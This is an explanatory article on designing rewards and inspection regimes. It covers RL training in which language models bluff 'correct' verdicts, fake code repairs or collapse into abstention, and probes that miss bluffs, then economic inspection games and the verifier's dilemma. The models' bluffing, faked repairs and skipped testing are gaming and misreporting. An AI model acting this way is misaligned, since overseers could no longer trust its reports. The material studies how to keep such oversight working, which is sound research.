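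A designer might also give a small reward for counterexamples that fail, to encourage attempts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested this kind of partial credit on mathematical statements. Valid counterexamples were about as common with partial credit (50.2%) as with all-or-nothing rewards (49.7%), but partial credit led to more false counterexamples and fewer abstentions.

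### What one training step does

Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a second network to estimate a baseline for this comparison.

Suppose a program is buggy, with b = 0.3 and r = 0.51. The model bluffs in four of eight answers and offers counterexamples in the other four, three of which work. The average reward is 0.34. Each bluff earns 0.04 less than the average, each working counterexample earns 0.17 more, and the failed one earns 0.34 less. Training on this group makes bluffing less likely and teaches the model to write better counterexamples. If all eight answers were bluffs, each would earn exactly the average, so further training cannot correct a model that has stopped offering counterexamples.

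Bottman and Oblomkov left out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, following *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which showed that the division gives some questions more weight than others. They calculated that including it would lower the threshold for one of their models to a pr/b of about 0.77, but they did not train a model to test this. The threshold may therefore not be 1 under standard GRPO.

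### The pull of correct programs

The simple comparison covers only buggy programs. Training also includes correct ones, and learning to say "correct" about those makes the model more likely to say it about buggy programs too.

Write h for the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. On average, a group of answers pushes the log-odds of that verdict in proportion to

h(1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − average reward for "correct")

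The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model gives each verdict half the time and zero when it always gives the same verdict. The difference in reward is pr − b on a buggy program and −b on a correct one, where no counterexample can work.

Let V be the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs and W the same sum over the correct ones. Let s measure how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. A training step then makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

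V(pr − b) − sWb > 0

Dividing by Vb gives

**pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW/V**

Here p is an average that gives more weight to programs on which the model is undecided. For the 3-billion-parameter code model, s was 0.89 and W/V was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the plain rate of 0.735. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if pr/b, calculated with the plain rate, is above about 2.1.

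The requirement falls as the model becomes sure about the correct programs, because W shrinks towards zero and κ shrinks with it, leaving the simple comparison. In a run that starts with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ, the model should therefore become less honest at first and then recover, as long as it keeps making some attempts. The derivation assumes small steps and averages the many separate influences between programs, so it predicts the direction of a step better than the timing of a whole run.

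### Testing the threshold

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. In each puzzle, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows. It can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or "underivable" and list everything that does follow, and a program can check either answer. Bottman and Oblomkov still gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate programming tasks, where a verdict of "correct" can't be checked. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles with proofs two or three steps deep.

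They also trained two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, on short Python functions, half of which contained a single planted error. One function, which computes a term of an arithmetic progression, had n − 2 in place of n − 1. For the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, so that call is a valid counterexample. Hidden tests could have exposed every planted error, but the reward for "correct" never used them, so the planted errors stood in for errors that real tests would miss.

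Honesty here means the share of underivable puzzles or buggy programs on which the model's most likely answer is the honest verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov counted a run as surviving if its honesty ended at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. Every run with pr/b at 0.8 or below collapsed, and no run with pr/b above 1 did. Between those values, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time.

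To show this, they compared the real checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was the same as with the real checker at the start, but better attempts did not increase it.

| Puzzles | pr/b at the start | Honesty at the end, real checker | Honesty at the end, lottery |
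|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| Two-step | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Three-step | 0.92 | 20–47% (three runs) | 0–0.2% (three runs) |
| Two-step | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |

At 0.95, all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% honest. Meanwhile their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b above 1 while the models were still making attempts, and honesty recovered. By the end, their attempts succeeded 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and choosing easier puzzles explained only about 1 point of that gain. The lottery did nothing to raise the success rate, so bluffs kept their advantage until attempts had almost disappeared.

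Chance decides how some of these runs end. The two checked runs at 0.93 differed only in the order of their training data and looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the race between improvement and bluffing, and recorded the simulation's forecast for the three-step puzzles at 0.92 before those runs finished. The forecast gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of ending at 60% honesty or more, and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run ended that high and every lottery run collapsed, although the early fall was steeper than in the simulation.

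### Abstention and other safe options

The same comparison applies to abstention, where answering is the attempt and "I don't know" is the option with a certain payoff. A model that collapses then says "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for errors. At the start, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so abstaining scores better on average than answering once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

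At a quarter of that penalty, and at 0.8 times it, the model abstained on at most 3% of problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on 99% or more, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. At 1.25 times the penalty, where answering requires an accuracy of 75%, the model still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. A designer who looked only at the starting accuracy would have expected a collapse into abstention. No run used a lottery for abstention, but accuracy also rose in runs where the model hardly ever abstained, so skipping hard problems does not account for the improvement.

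Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, met the same kind of collapse in a maze where an agent could reach a goal for a reward of 1 or retreat to a safe square for less. Whenever the safe square paid 0.3 or more, training soon produced agents that always retreated. Instead of searching for a better payoff, they changed what training maximises. For a safe payoff of c, their objective is

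(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm gives successes more weight as they become rarer, so training keeps pushing the model back towards solving the task. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

### The early dip and the ceiling

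The early dip in honesty that κ predicts was shallow in the two-step puzzles. With pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to 94–98%. Honesty fell much further in the code models. The table gives results after 100 steps, except for Phi at pr/b = 1.25, which ran for 200.

| pr/b | Qwen coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
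|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At 1.25, the Qwen coder had dropped to 0% by step 30 and Phi to 7%, and both were still recovering when training stopped. A model can sometimes recover from a score of 0% because the score reflects only its most likely answer, and a few of its sampled answers may still be attempts. But at step 30, an engineer could not have told the Qwen run apart from the run at 0.95, which never recovered.

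At a ratio of 3, honesty about buggy programs rose from the start, but both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. The reward never paid for this. A false accusation earned nothing, while "correct" would have earned 0.3. The cause is the same spillover in the opposite direction: updates that favour "buggy" on buggy programs also favour it on correct ones, and a large enough r overwhelms the correct programs' own pull. If s′ is the strength of this reverse influence, the ceiling on pr/b is

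1 + W/(s′V)

again with the weighted success rate. For both code models it comes to about 2.2 in terms of the plain rate.

With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the Qwen coder's verdicts were right 73% of the time before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% after training at a ratio of 3, so the larger bonus made the model worse overall. For these models, the ceiling on r was also barely above the 2.1 needed to avoid the dip, which left a designer little room to choose an r that avoided both problems.

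Leaving the correct programs out of training does not help. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this once with the Qwen coder at 1.25. The dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model recognised 92% of buggy programs instead of 26%, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem in larger models trained to repair buggy code, with a reward for passing tests. When asked to debug correct programs, a 4-billion-parameter model left 19% of them unchanged, down from 31% before training, and a 27-billion-parameter model left 27% unchanged, also down from 31%. Adding a reward for changing only the lines that needed it raised these shares to 48% and 46%, even though training never included a correct program.

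### Generous pay first, then a cut

A designer who wants to stay well below the ceiling may prefer a bonus that is too small to keep the untrained model making attempts. Given the race, the designer could start with a larger bonus. While r is high, the model keeps making attempts, its success rate p rises, and its verdicts on the other items settle, so κ falls. The designer can then cut r, provided that pr/b stays above 1 at the higher p.

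On the two-step puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut it to 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. Because the success rate had risen to 0.87, the actual ratio after the cut was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for the next 100 steps, without the large drops seen in the four runs that had started at 0.95.

On the three-step puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only valid evidence, gave nothing for bluffs, and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the payoffs were cut, three runs never fell below 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Without the generous phase, runs at the same reduced payoffs fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

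The check also matters while the payoff is high. When the lottery replaced it on the two-step puzzles, the model stayed honest during this phase but did not improve. The real checker replaced the lottery when the payoff was cut, but honesty still fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on code, where the low ceiling gives designers the most reason to use it.

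### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Before training, they fitted the probe to separate the two kinds of puzzle, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

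The models still distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles internally but had stopped reporting the difference, which supports calling their answers bluffs. But the internal signal had also shifted, so the probe, with its original cutoff, classed 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. An overseer using it as a lie detector would have missed more than half of the bluffs.

### Paying for evidence in larger models

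Bottman and Oblomkov's models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps at a time. Each code result comes from a single run, as do most of the points that mark the threshold. They deliberately built the flaw into the reward, and the checker was a fixed program, not an auditor that learns alongside the model. It is an open question whether the same numbers would hold for a frontier model on real software.

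Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge competition programs, using the contest's hidden tests to decide which verdicts were right. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model largely stopped testing the programs. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well in training by calling most of them faulty without reading them.

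They then gave a reward of only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and most of the remaining reward for an input that broke it. The model's success rate at finding such inputs rose from 41% to 63%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71% to 87%. They also tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model recognised fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

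Xu and colleagues went further and stopped rewarding the verdict that cannot be checked. Their method makes programs that fail a test less likely but never directly reinforces those that pass. The penalty is weaker when few answers in the group pass and disappears when none do, because the model then has no better alternative to move towards. Across five sets of code, logic and mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 48.9% after ordinary GRPO and 46.9% before training. That measure suits a user who can recognise the right answer among sixteen, but it does not show how often an answer that passes the tests is correct.

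## Bonuses and fines when the overseer decides whether to inspect

In the training methods described so far, a program checks every answer at almost no cost. An overseer who has to pay for each inspection will decide whether it is worth the money based partly on the bonuses and fines. A bonus for honest work can then lead to more cheating, even though it gives the agent a stronger reason to be honest.

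### The inspection game

Economists study this situation with the inspection game, in which an agent (usually an employee) decides whether to work or shirk while an overseer (usually the employer) decides whether to inspect. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) uses the game to compare fines with bonuses.

Working costs the agent c and brings the overseer revenue v. An inspection costs the overseer h. The overseer pays a wage w unless an inspection shows that the agent shirked. The designer can add a fine f, which the agent pays the overseer if caught shirking, and a bonus b, which the overseer pays the agent if an inspection shows that the agent worked. The wage is larger than both c and h, and inspections are always accurate. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

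| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | w + b − c, v − w − b − h | w − c, v − w |
| Agent shirks | −f, f − h | w, −w |

With no fine or bonus, no pair of fixed choices is stable, as in the coding example. If the agent works, the overseer stops inspecting. The agent then shirks, which makes inspections worthwhile again.

The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each party's rate must leave the other indifferent between its two options. A working agent gets w − c, while a shirking agent gets w only if the overseer does not inspect. These are equal on average when the overseer inspects at a rate of c/w. An inspection always costs h but saves w only if the agent is shirking, so the overseer is indifferent when the agent shirks at a rate of h/w. Each party's rate thus depends on the other's costs.

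A fine of f raises a caught agent's loss from w to w + f. The overseer keeps the fine, so its gain from catching an agent rises by the same amount. The probability of inspection falls to c/(w + f), and the probability of shirking falls to h/(w + f).

A bonus lowers inspection in the same way, to c/(w + b), because an agent who might earn a bonus needs less watching. But each inspection now costs the overseer h plus a bonus whenever the agent turns out to have worked. With a shirking rate of y, inspections break even when

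yw = h + (1 − y)b

which gives a shirking rate of **(h + b)/(w + b)**. This is higher than h/w, and it rises with the bonus. An overseer who must pay for every piece of honest work it finds will look only if it expects to find a good deal of shirking. If shirking were rarer, the overseer would stop inspecting, and the agent would then have no reason to work.

With both a fine and a bonus, the two rates are

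inspection = c/(w + b + f)

shirking = (h + b)/(w + b + f)

Because the bonus increases shirking, adding a fine brings shirking below its original level of h/w only if f is larger than b(w − h)/h. With a wage of 20, an inspection cost of 8 and a bonus of 20, the fine has to exceed 30.

### Who pays the bonus and who keeps the fine

The bonus increases shirking only because the overseer pays it. If a third party pays it instead, such as a regulator or another department of the company, finding honest work costs the overseer nothing extra. The shirking rate is then h/(w + f) regardless of the bonus's size, and the bonus's only effect is that the overseer inspects less often.

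Likewise, if the fine goes to a third party, catching a shirker saves the overseer only the wage, and shirking stays at h/w however large the fine is. The inspection rate is the same whoever pays the bonus or receives the fine, because this makes no difference to the agent.

The next table uses a wage of 20, a working cost of 15, an inspection cost of 8, and a fine and bonus of 20 each. The last column is the shirking rate multiplied by the chance of no inspection.

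| Design | Inspection | Shirking | Shirking that goes uninspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Overseer keeps the fine | 37.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Third party receives the fine | 37.5% | 40% | 25% |
| Overseer pays the bonus | 37.5% | 70% | 44% |
| Third party pays the bonus | 37.5% | 40% | 25% |
| Overseer pays the bonus and keeps the fine | 25% | 47% | 35% |
| Third party pays the bonus, overseer keeps the fine | 25% | 20% | 15% |

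The last column matters most when an inspection can stop the damage, for example when an engineer finds a fake repair before the company ships it. By this measure, even the design that looks best in the table is slightly worse than no fine. Its fine halves shirking but also halves inspection, so the share of jobs with uninspected shirking rises from 10% to 12.5%. That share returns to 10% only when the fine reaches 40.

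A company that wants to reward clean audits should therefore not charge the rewards to the auditors' own budget. If the money comes from elsewhere, the bonus does no harm and reduces the number of inspections, but in this equilibrium it does not make anyone more honest.

### What people did

Nosenzo and colleagues ran the game in 15 sessions of ten people, who played 40 rounds and then another 80. The predicted shirking rates are for a game in which the fine and the bonus each equal the wage, as in the numbers above.

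| | Predicted shirking | Observed shirking | Observed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 44% | 81% |
| Fine | 20% | 23% | 62% |
| Bonus | 70% | 50% | 45% |

The fine worked about as well as the theory predicts. The bonus did much less harm than predicted, but it didn't help either. Overseers inspected much less when they had to pay a bonus than when they could collect a fine, although the theory predicts that a fine and a bonus of the same size lower the inspection rate equally.

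Nosenzo and colleagues noted that the weak effect of the bonus agrees with recent behavioural theories. A likely reason is that people respond to their own payoffs more directly than the equilibrium allows. In a mixed equilibrium, the agent has no preference between working and shirking and chooses each at the rate that leaves the overseer indifferent, but its own payoffs give it no reason to keep to that rate. A bonus for working makes a real employee more inclined to work, and more expensive inspections make a real employer less inclined to inspect.

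Suppose the model is changed slightly so that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and each extra point of expected payoff multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 1.22. With the numbers used above, the shirking rate is then 58% with no fine or bonus, 22% with the fine and 61% with the bonus. The inspection rates are 67%, 54% and 32% respectively. These rates differ from those in the experiment, but in both cases the fine reduces shirking sharply, the bonus hardly changes it, and inspection falls most with the bonus.

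The bonus looks worse when judged by the share of jobs with uninspected shirking. If the players chose independently of each other, that share was about 8% in the control condition, 9% with the fine and 28% with the bonus. The share was higher with the bonus mostly because inspection fell.

### Whether larger penalties reduce cheating

In Becker's model of crime, a larger punishment always deters some offenders, because society fixes the chance of conviction. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that the chance of being caught is not independent of people's behaviour, as the chance of rain is, because police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't. He called the mistake of ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who finds a footprint and realises that he is not alone.

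The police officers in Tsebelis's game do not receive the fines. They prefer to enforce the law when people break it and to save the effort when people don't. The equilibrium rate of violations depends only on the officers' payoffs, as in the row of the table where a third party receives the fine. A larger penalty leaves violations unchanged and reduces enforcement. Tsebelis showed that rewards for obeying the law, such as welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive, have the same effect.

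The coding example has this structure too, since the engineers who test repairs do not collect the penalties. In equilibrium, they check a quarter of all repairs, and the model fakes a quarter of its repairs. Raising the penalty from 15 to 55 would halve the checking rate to one in eight, but the model would still fake a quarter of its repairs, so more fakes would reach users.

Tsebelis applied this result to any organisation with superiors and subordinates. Managers who can set rewards and penalties will want both to be large, but only because they can then monitor less. To reduce misconduct, they have to change the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring, which is the purpose of contracts for overseers.

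Tsebelis argued that the same equilibrium holds even if each side only compares how well its two options did in the last period and moves towards the better one. The argument is therefore relevant to two models in training, one of which works while the other inspects.

Tsebelis's empirical support was weaker. He relied mainly on earlier research that had failed to find a clear effect of penalties on crime, including a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that called the evidence insufficient. But legislators often raise penalties when crime is rising, as Tsebelis acknowledged. That could hide a real deterrent effect, so the missing correlation is only weak evidence for the game over Becker's model.

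#### The replies

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) objected in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that penalties do affect behaviour if the policymaker moves first and the public responds. They added that even if both sides choose at the same time, penalties are irrelevant only when the choices are all-or-nothing and the change in the penalty is small.

The second objection is easiest to see with an agent that can cheat a little or a lot. Let s be the share of its work on which it cheats, and let x be the intensity of inspection. Suppose cheating brings the agent 10s − 5s², so each further bit of cheating is worth less, and inspection costs it xFs on average, where F is the size of the penalty. The overseer gains 10sx from inspecting and pays 5x². Each side's best reply to the other is then

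agent: 10 − 10s = xF

overseer: x = s

so that

s = x = 10/(10 + F)

When the penalty rises from 10 to 30, cheating and inspection both fall from 50% to 25%. The overseer still inspects less as the agent becomes more honest, but only gradually, so the higher penalty keeps part of its deterrent effect.

Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two richer models, one with several levels of offence and one in which neither side is sure of the other's payoffs. In both, penalties again changed police behaviour but not the amount of crime. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, then worked out when penalties affect offending and when they affect only inspection, for an agent with several fixed options and an overseer that cannot commit. The penalties determine which options the agent randomises between, but for a given set of options they don't affect how often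 it chooses each one. Small changes in penalties therefore affect only inspection, while large ones can change which kind of cheating occurs.

In an example loosely based on Franckx's model, the agent can do a careful repair at a cost of 10, do a sloppy one at a cost of 4, or fake one at no cost. A check costs the overseer 4 and is worth 5 if it exposes a sloppy repair and 20 if it exposes a fake. The fine is 30 for a sloppy repair and 40 for a fake. In equilibrium, the overseer checks a quarter of the time, and the agent does a careful repair 80% of the time and fakes the repair the rest of the time.

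Raising the fine for fakes to 60 eliminates them, because sloppy work becomes the better way to cheat. The overseer then checks only a fifth of the time, and the agent does sloppy work 80% of the time. A designer would call this a success if they counted fakes, but a disaster if they counted careful repairs. The average amount of cheating, measured by what a check is worth to the overseer, does not change.

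Raising penalties also matters when they start out too small to deter cheating. If the bonus and penalty in the coding example summed to 5, less than the gain of 10 from cheating, the model would fake every repair even if the engineers tested them all. Raising the sum above 10 would cut cheating from 100% to 25%. Raising it further would reduce only how often the engineers test repairs.

Shirking fell by almost half in the experiment with fines, but this does not settle the dispute, because the overseers kept the fines and Tsebelis's own reasoning predicts less shirking in that case. According to Franckx, the penalty does not affect the agent's equilibrium choice as long as it has no value in itself to the overseer. The results for the bonus, however, count against a strict reading of Tsebelis, since they suggest that people respond to their own payoffs as well as to their opponent's incentives.

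### Fixing the inspection rate in advance

Tsebelis argued that an overseer could not keep inspecting above the equilibrium rate, because the public would stop breaking the law and the police would then want to cut back. But an overseer who can commit to an inspection rate keeps inspecting even when agents are honest, and the paradox disappears.

If the overseer fixes the inspection rate at x, the agent loses x(w + b + f) on average by shirking and saves c. It works if

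**x(w + b + f) ≥ c**

This is the basic condition for honesty, assuming no false alarms and counting the wage as part of what a caught agent loses. Fines and bonuses of equal size now deter shirking equally well. With the numbers used above, either a fine of 20 or a bonus of 20 lets the overseer prevent all shirking by inspecting slightly more than 37.5% of the time, instead of 75%.

They do not cost the overseer the same. The next table gives the overseer's average payoff when the agent's work is worth 40.

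| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 4 | 14 |
| Fine of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Bonus of 20 | −8 | 9.5 |

Commitment helps in every row. With a fine, the overseer spends 3 on inspections and never collects the fine, because the agent always works. With a bonus, it also spends 3 on inspections but pays out 7.5 in bonuses. The bonuses cost more than the 3 it saves by inspecting less, so an overseer who can commit and already withholds the wage from shirkers has no reason to add a bonus at its own expense.

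An overseer may not need to promise formally to inspect at a set rate. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a single inspector who plans ahead and faces a population of offenders who do not. This inspector gets the same payoff as one who can commit to a rate of inspection. Inspecting less today saves money, but would-be offenders learn that cheating is worthwhile, and a patient inspector takes that into account. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, studied a harder case, in which catching a violation can also repair the harm, so the enforcer has a further reason to respond to violations as they happen.

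#### Paying the overseer for each catch

Rewarding the overseer for finding cheating is the obvious way to reduce it when the overseer cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance, but may increase cheating when the overseer can. Andreozzi argued that rewarding police officers can increase crime. That result assumes an inspector who moves first and chooses the inspection rate with the public's response in mind. Such an inspector can foresee that a rate high enough to deter everyone would leave no offenders to catch for a reward.

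The effect appears in a simple case with many agents. Suppose their gains from cheating are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and that an agent who is caught loses 40. An inspection rate of x deters everyone whose gain is below 40x, so inspecting half the time deters them all. Each act of cheating does the overseer 12 of harm, whether or not it is caught, each inspection costs 3, and each catch earns the overseer a reward r. The rate that suits the overseer best is

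x = (21 + r)/4r

up to a maximum of one half. For any reward up to 21, the overseer inspects half the time and nobody cheats. At a reward of 42 it inspects only 37.5% of the time, and a quarter of the agents cheat. At 84 the cheating rate is 37.5%, and it approaches 50% as the reward grows.

The result depends on the overseer already caring about the harm from cheating. If cheating did this overseer no harm, it would not inspect without a reward, and everyone would cheat. A reward of 6 would reduce cheating to 75%, and larger rewards would bring it close to 50% but never below. So paying for each catch helps when the overseer is indifferent to the harm, but hurts when it cares about the harm and can plan ahead.

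Rewards for catches can also encourage false accusations. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models officers who divide a budget between patrolling and investigating, where investigation makes thieves more likely to be punished and innocent people less likely. The equilibrium includes both true and false positives, so the model can be used to compare police incentives by their effects on innocent people as well as thieves.

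#### Choosing the best audit policy

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied how an overseer should set its inspection rate when agents report a private fact about themselves to claim a payment, as applicants for welfare benefits do. The overseer announces in advance how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. If more than one equilibrium is then possible among the agents, the analysis assumes the one that is worst for the overseer.

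In their two-type example, half the agents are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An agent caught making a false claim for 2 pays a penalty of 4. A low-type agent who claims 2 gets 2 − 4p on average, where p is the audit rate for high claims, and would get 1 by telling the truth, so honesty is the better choice only if p is above a quarter. Auditing low claims is pointless because nobody gains by making a false one.

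At an audit rate of exactly a quarter, low-type agents are indifferent between lying and being honest, and in the worst case they all lie. The overseer's payoff is then 0.25, but just above a quarter it is nearly 1.875. Strictly, there is no best policy, because for any rate above a quarter, a slightly lower one would be better. In practice an overseer should leave a margin, because a rate slightly too low can be far worse than one slightly too high.

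Das and colleagues also proved that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the overseer worse off. If the penalty doubles from 4 to 8, the overseer can halve its audit rate without changing any agent's incentives. This is Becker's argument, and it holds here because the overseer commits to the new rate.

A fixed audit budget creates another problem, because each additional liar lowers the chance that the others are audited. Take 100 agents in the same example and suppose the overseer can afford 20 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 50 high claims, each with a 40% chance of an audit, and agents earn more by being honest. If everyone claims the high payment, the same 20 audits cover 100 claims, so the chance falls to 20% and lying earns more. Both outcomes are equilibria. Das and colleagues calculated the budget the overseer must exceed to rule out the second one, which is 25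 audits in this example. At or below that number, everyone lying is an equilibrium under every audit policy the overseer can afford.

They also asked whether the overseer gains by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. An overseer that pays for each audit and has no fixed budget does just as well by announcing a rule in advance, provided that penalties grow no faster in proportion than the payments claimed.

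### Rewards and sanctions at the overseer's discretion

Many overseers deal with the same agent repeatedly and can decide after each job whether to reward or punish. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), the same employer and employee played together for at least 70 rounds. An employee caught shirking automatically lost the wage. In most versions the employer could also spend up to five tokens after each round. Each token cost the employer one point and either raised or lowered the employee's earnings by three.

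In a single round, a selfish employer would never spend a token, so the tokens should have no effect, and the rates of shirking and inspection should both be 75%. Repeated play makes better outcomes possible. An employer who gives the maximum reward every round and never inspects keeps 40 points a round. Withholding the reward brings 45 points once, but if cooperation then collapses, the employer earns only about 15 a round. Giving the reward is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in six.

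The experimenters varied whether employers could use tokens only after an inspection or at any time.

| Tools available to the employer | Inspection | Shirking | Employer's earnings | Employee's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% | 22.8 | 20.1 |
| Sanctions, only after inspection | 56% | 29% | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| Rewards, only after inspection | 76% | 29% | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| Both, only after inspection | 66% | 31% | 25.0 | 22.1 |
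| Sanctions, at any time | 55% | 29% | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Rewards, at any time | 32% | 15% | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Both, at any time | 20% | 11% | 35.5 | 29.2 |

When tokens required an inspection, rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally, but employers who relied on rewards inspected more often. When employers could use tokens without inspecting, rewards did much better. The bonus in the 2014 game made inspections more expensive. A reward that needs no inspection avoids this expense and lets the employer thank the employee without checking up on them.

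Sanctions seemed to work mainly as a threat. Employees who were caught shirking and given the largest possible sanction shirked again in the next round about half the time, about as often as after no sanction. Employees who had worked without an inspection and received the largest reward shirked in the next round 2% of the time, compared with 32% of those who received nothing. Employers chose when to give rewards, so some of this gap may reflect pairs who were already getting on well, but comparisons within the same pair also showed less shirking after rewards. Employers who had both tools and could use them at any time gave rewards in 71% of rounds and sanctions in 5%.

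Two features of the design favoured rewards. First, each token was worth three times as much to the employee as it cost the employer. Second, the employer learned from the round's earnings whether the employee had worked, so it could reward honest work without inspecting it. In sessions where tokens required an inspection and the ratio was one to one, neither rewards nor fines made a significant difference.

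An engineer who leaves a coding model's repair untested has no such information, and a reward for unchecked work would also go to fake repairs. The versions in which tokens required an inspection match that kind of oversight more closely. In those versions, sanctions achieved the same reduction in shirking as rewards with an inspection rate 20 percentage points lower.

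## Paying overseers to keep checking when errors are rare

In the inspection game, overseers pay for their own inspections and lose out when they miss cheating. Many real overseers do neither, such as the reviewers a company may hire to test its coding model's repairs, or the private firms a government may license to audit AI developers. These overseers need incentives to check, because checking takes effort and whoever sets the incentives usually sees only the verdict. When nearly all the work is honest, a reviewer who tests every repair and one who approves them all without reading them submit almost identical reports.

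### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain jointly without a central authority. Some developers want to use blockchains to sell machine learning computation, with one party running a model and others earning fees for confirming the result. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three assumptions:

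- The overseer's report is binary, such as "success" or "fail".
- Honest work always passes an honest check.
- Checking costs the overseer something.

Under these assumptions, no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the agent always works honestly and the overseer always checks.

Suppose the agent is honest. An overseer who checks the work finds nothing wrong, reports "success", and receives a payment w minus the cost of checking, h. An overseer who reports "success" without checking also receives w, because the report and the work are the same, but saves h. Raising w doesn't change this difference. Neither does a penalty for approving bad work, because there is no bad work to approve. But once the overseer stops checking, the agent has no reason to stay honest.

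The theorem does not rule out a mixed equilibrium like the one in the inspection game. But the bonus for catching cheating must grow as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose a check costs a reviewer 3 and catches nine fake repairs in ten. A bonus of about 13 per catch covers the cost of checking if the model fakes a quarter of its repairs, but the bonus must be about 3,300 if the model fakes one in a thousand.

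A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping one of its assumptions. *VeriLLM* (2025) drops the first by requiring overseers to report more than a yes or no. Overseers rerun a language model's computation and commit to a digital fingerprint of the numbers it produced. They learn which of those numbers they must reveal only after they have committed, so an overseer who skipped the computation has almost no chance of getting them right. This works when checking means repeating a fixed calculation, but a person who reads a safety report leaves no comparable evidence of having read it carefully.

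### Human overseers of reliable AI

Real AI systems make mistakes, but better systems leave overseers fewer to find. The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. The two Wharton School professors call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm may then rationally delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged.

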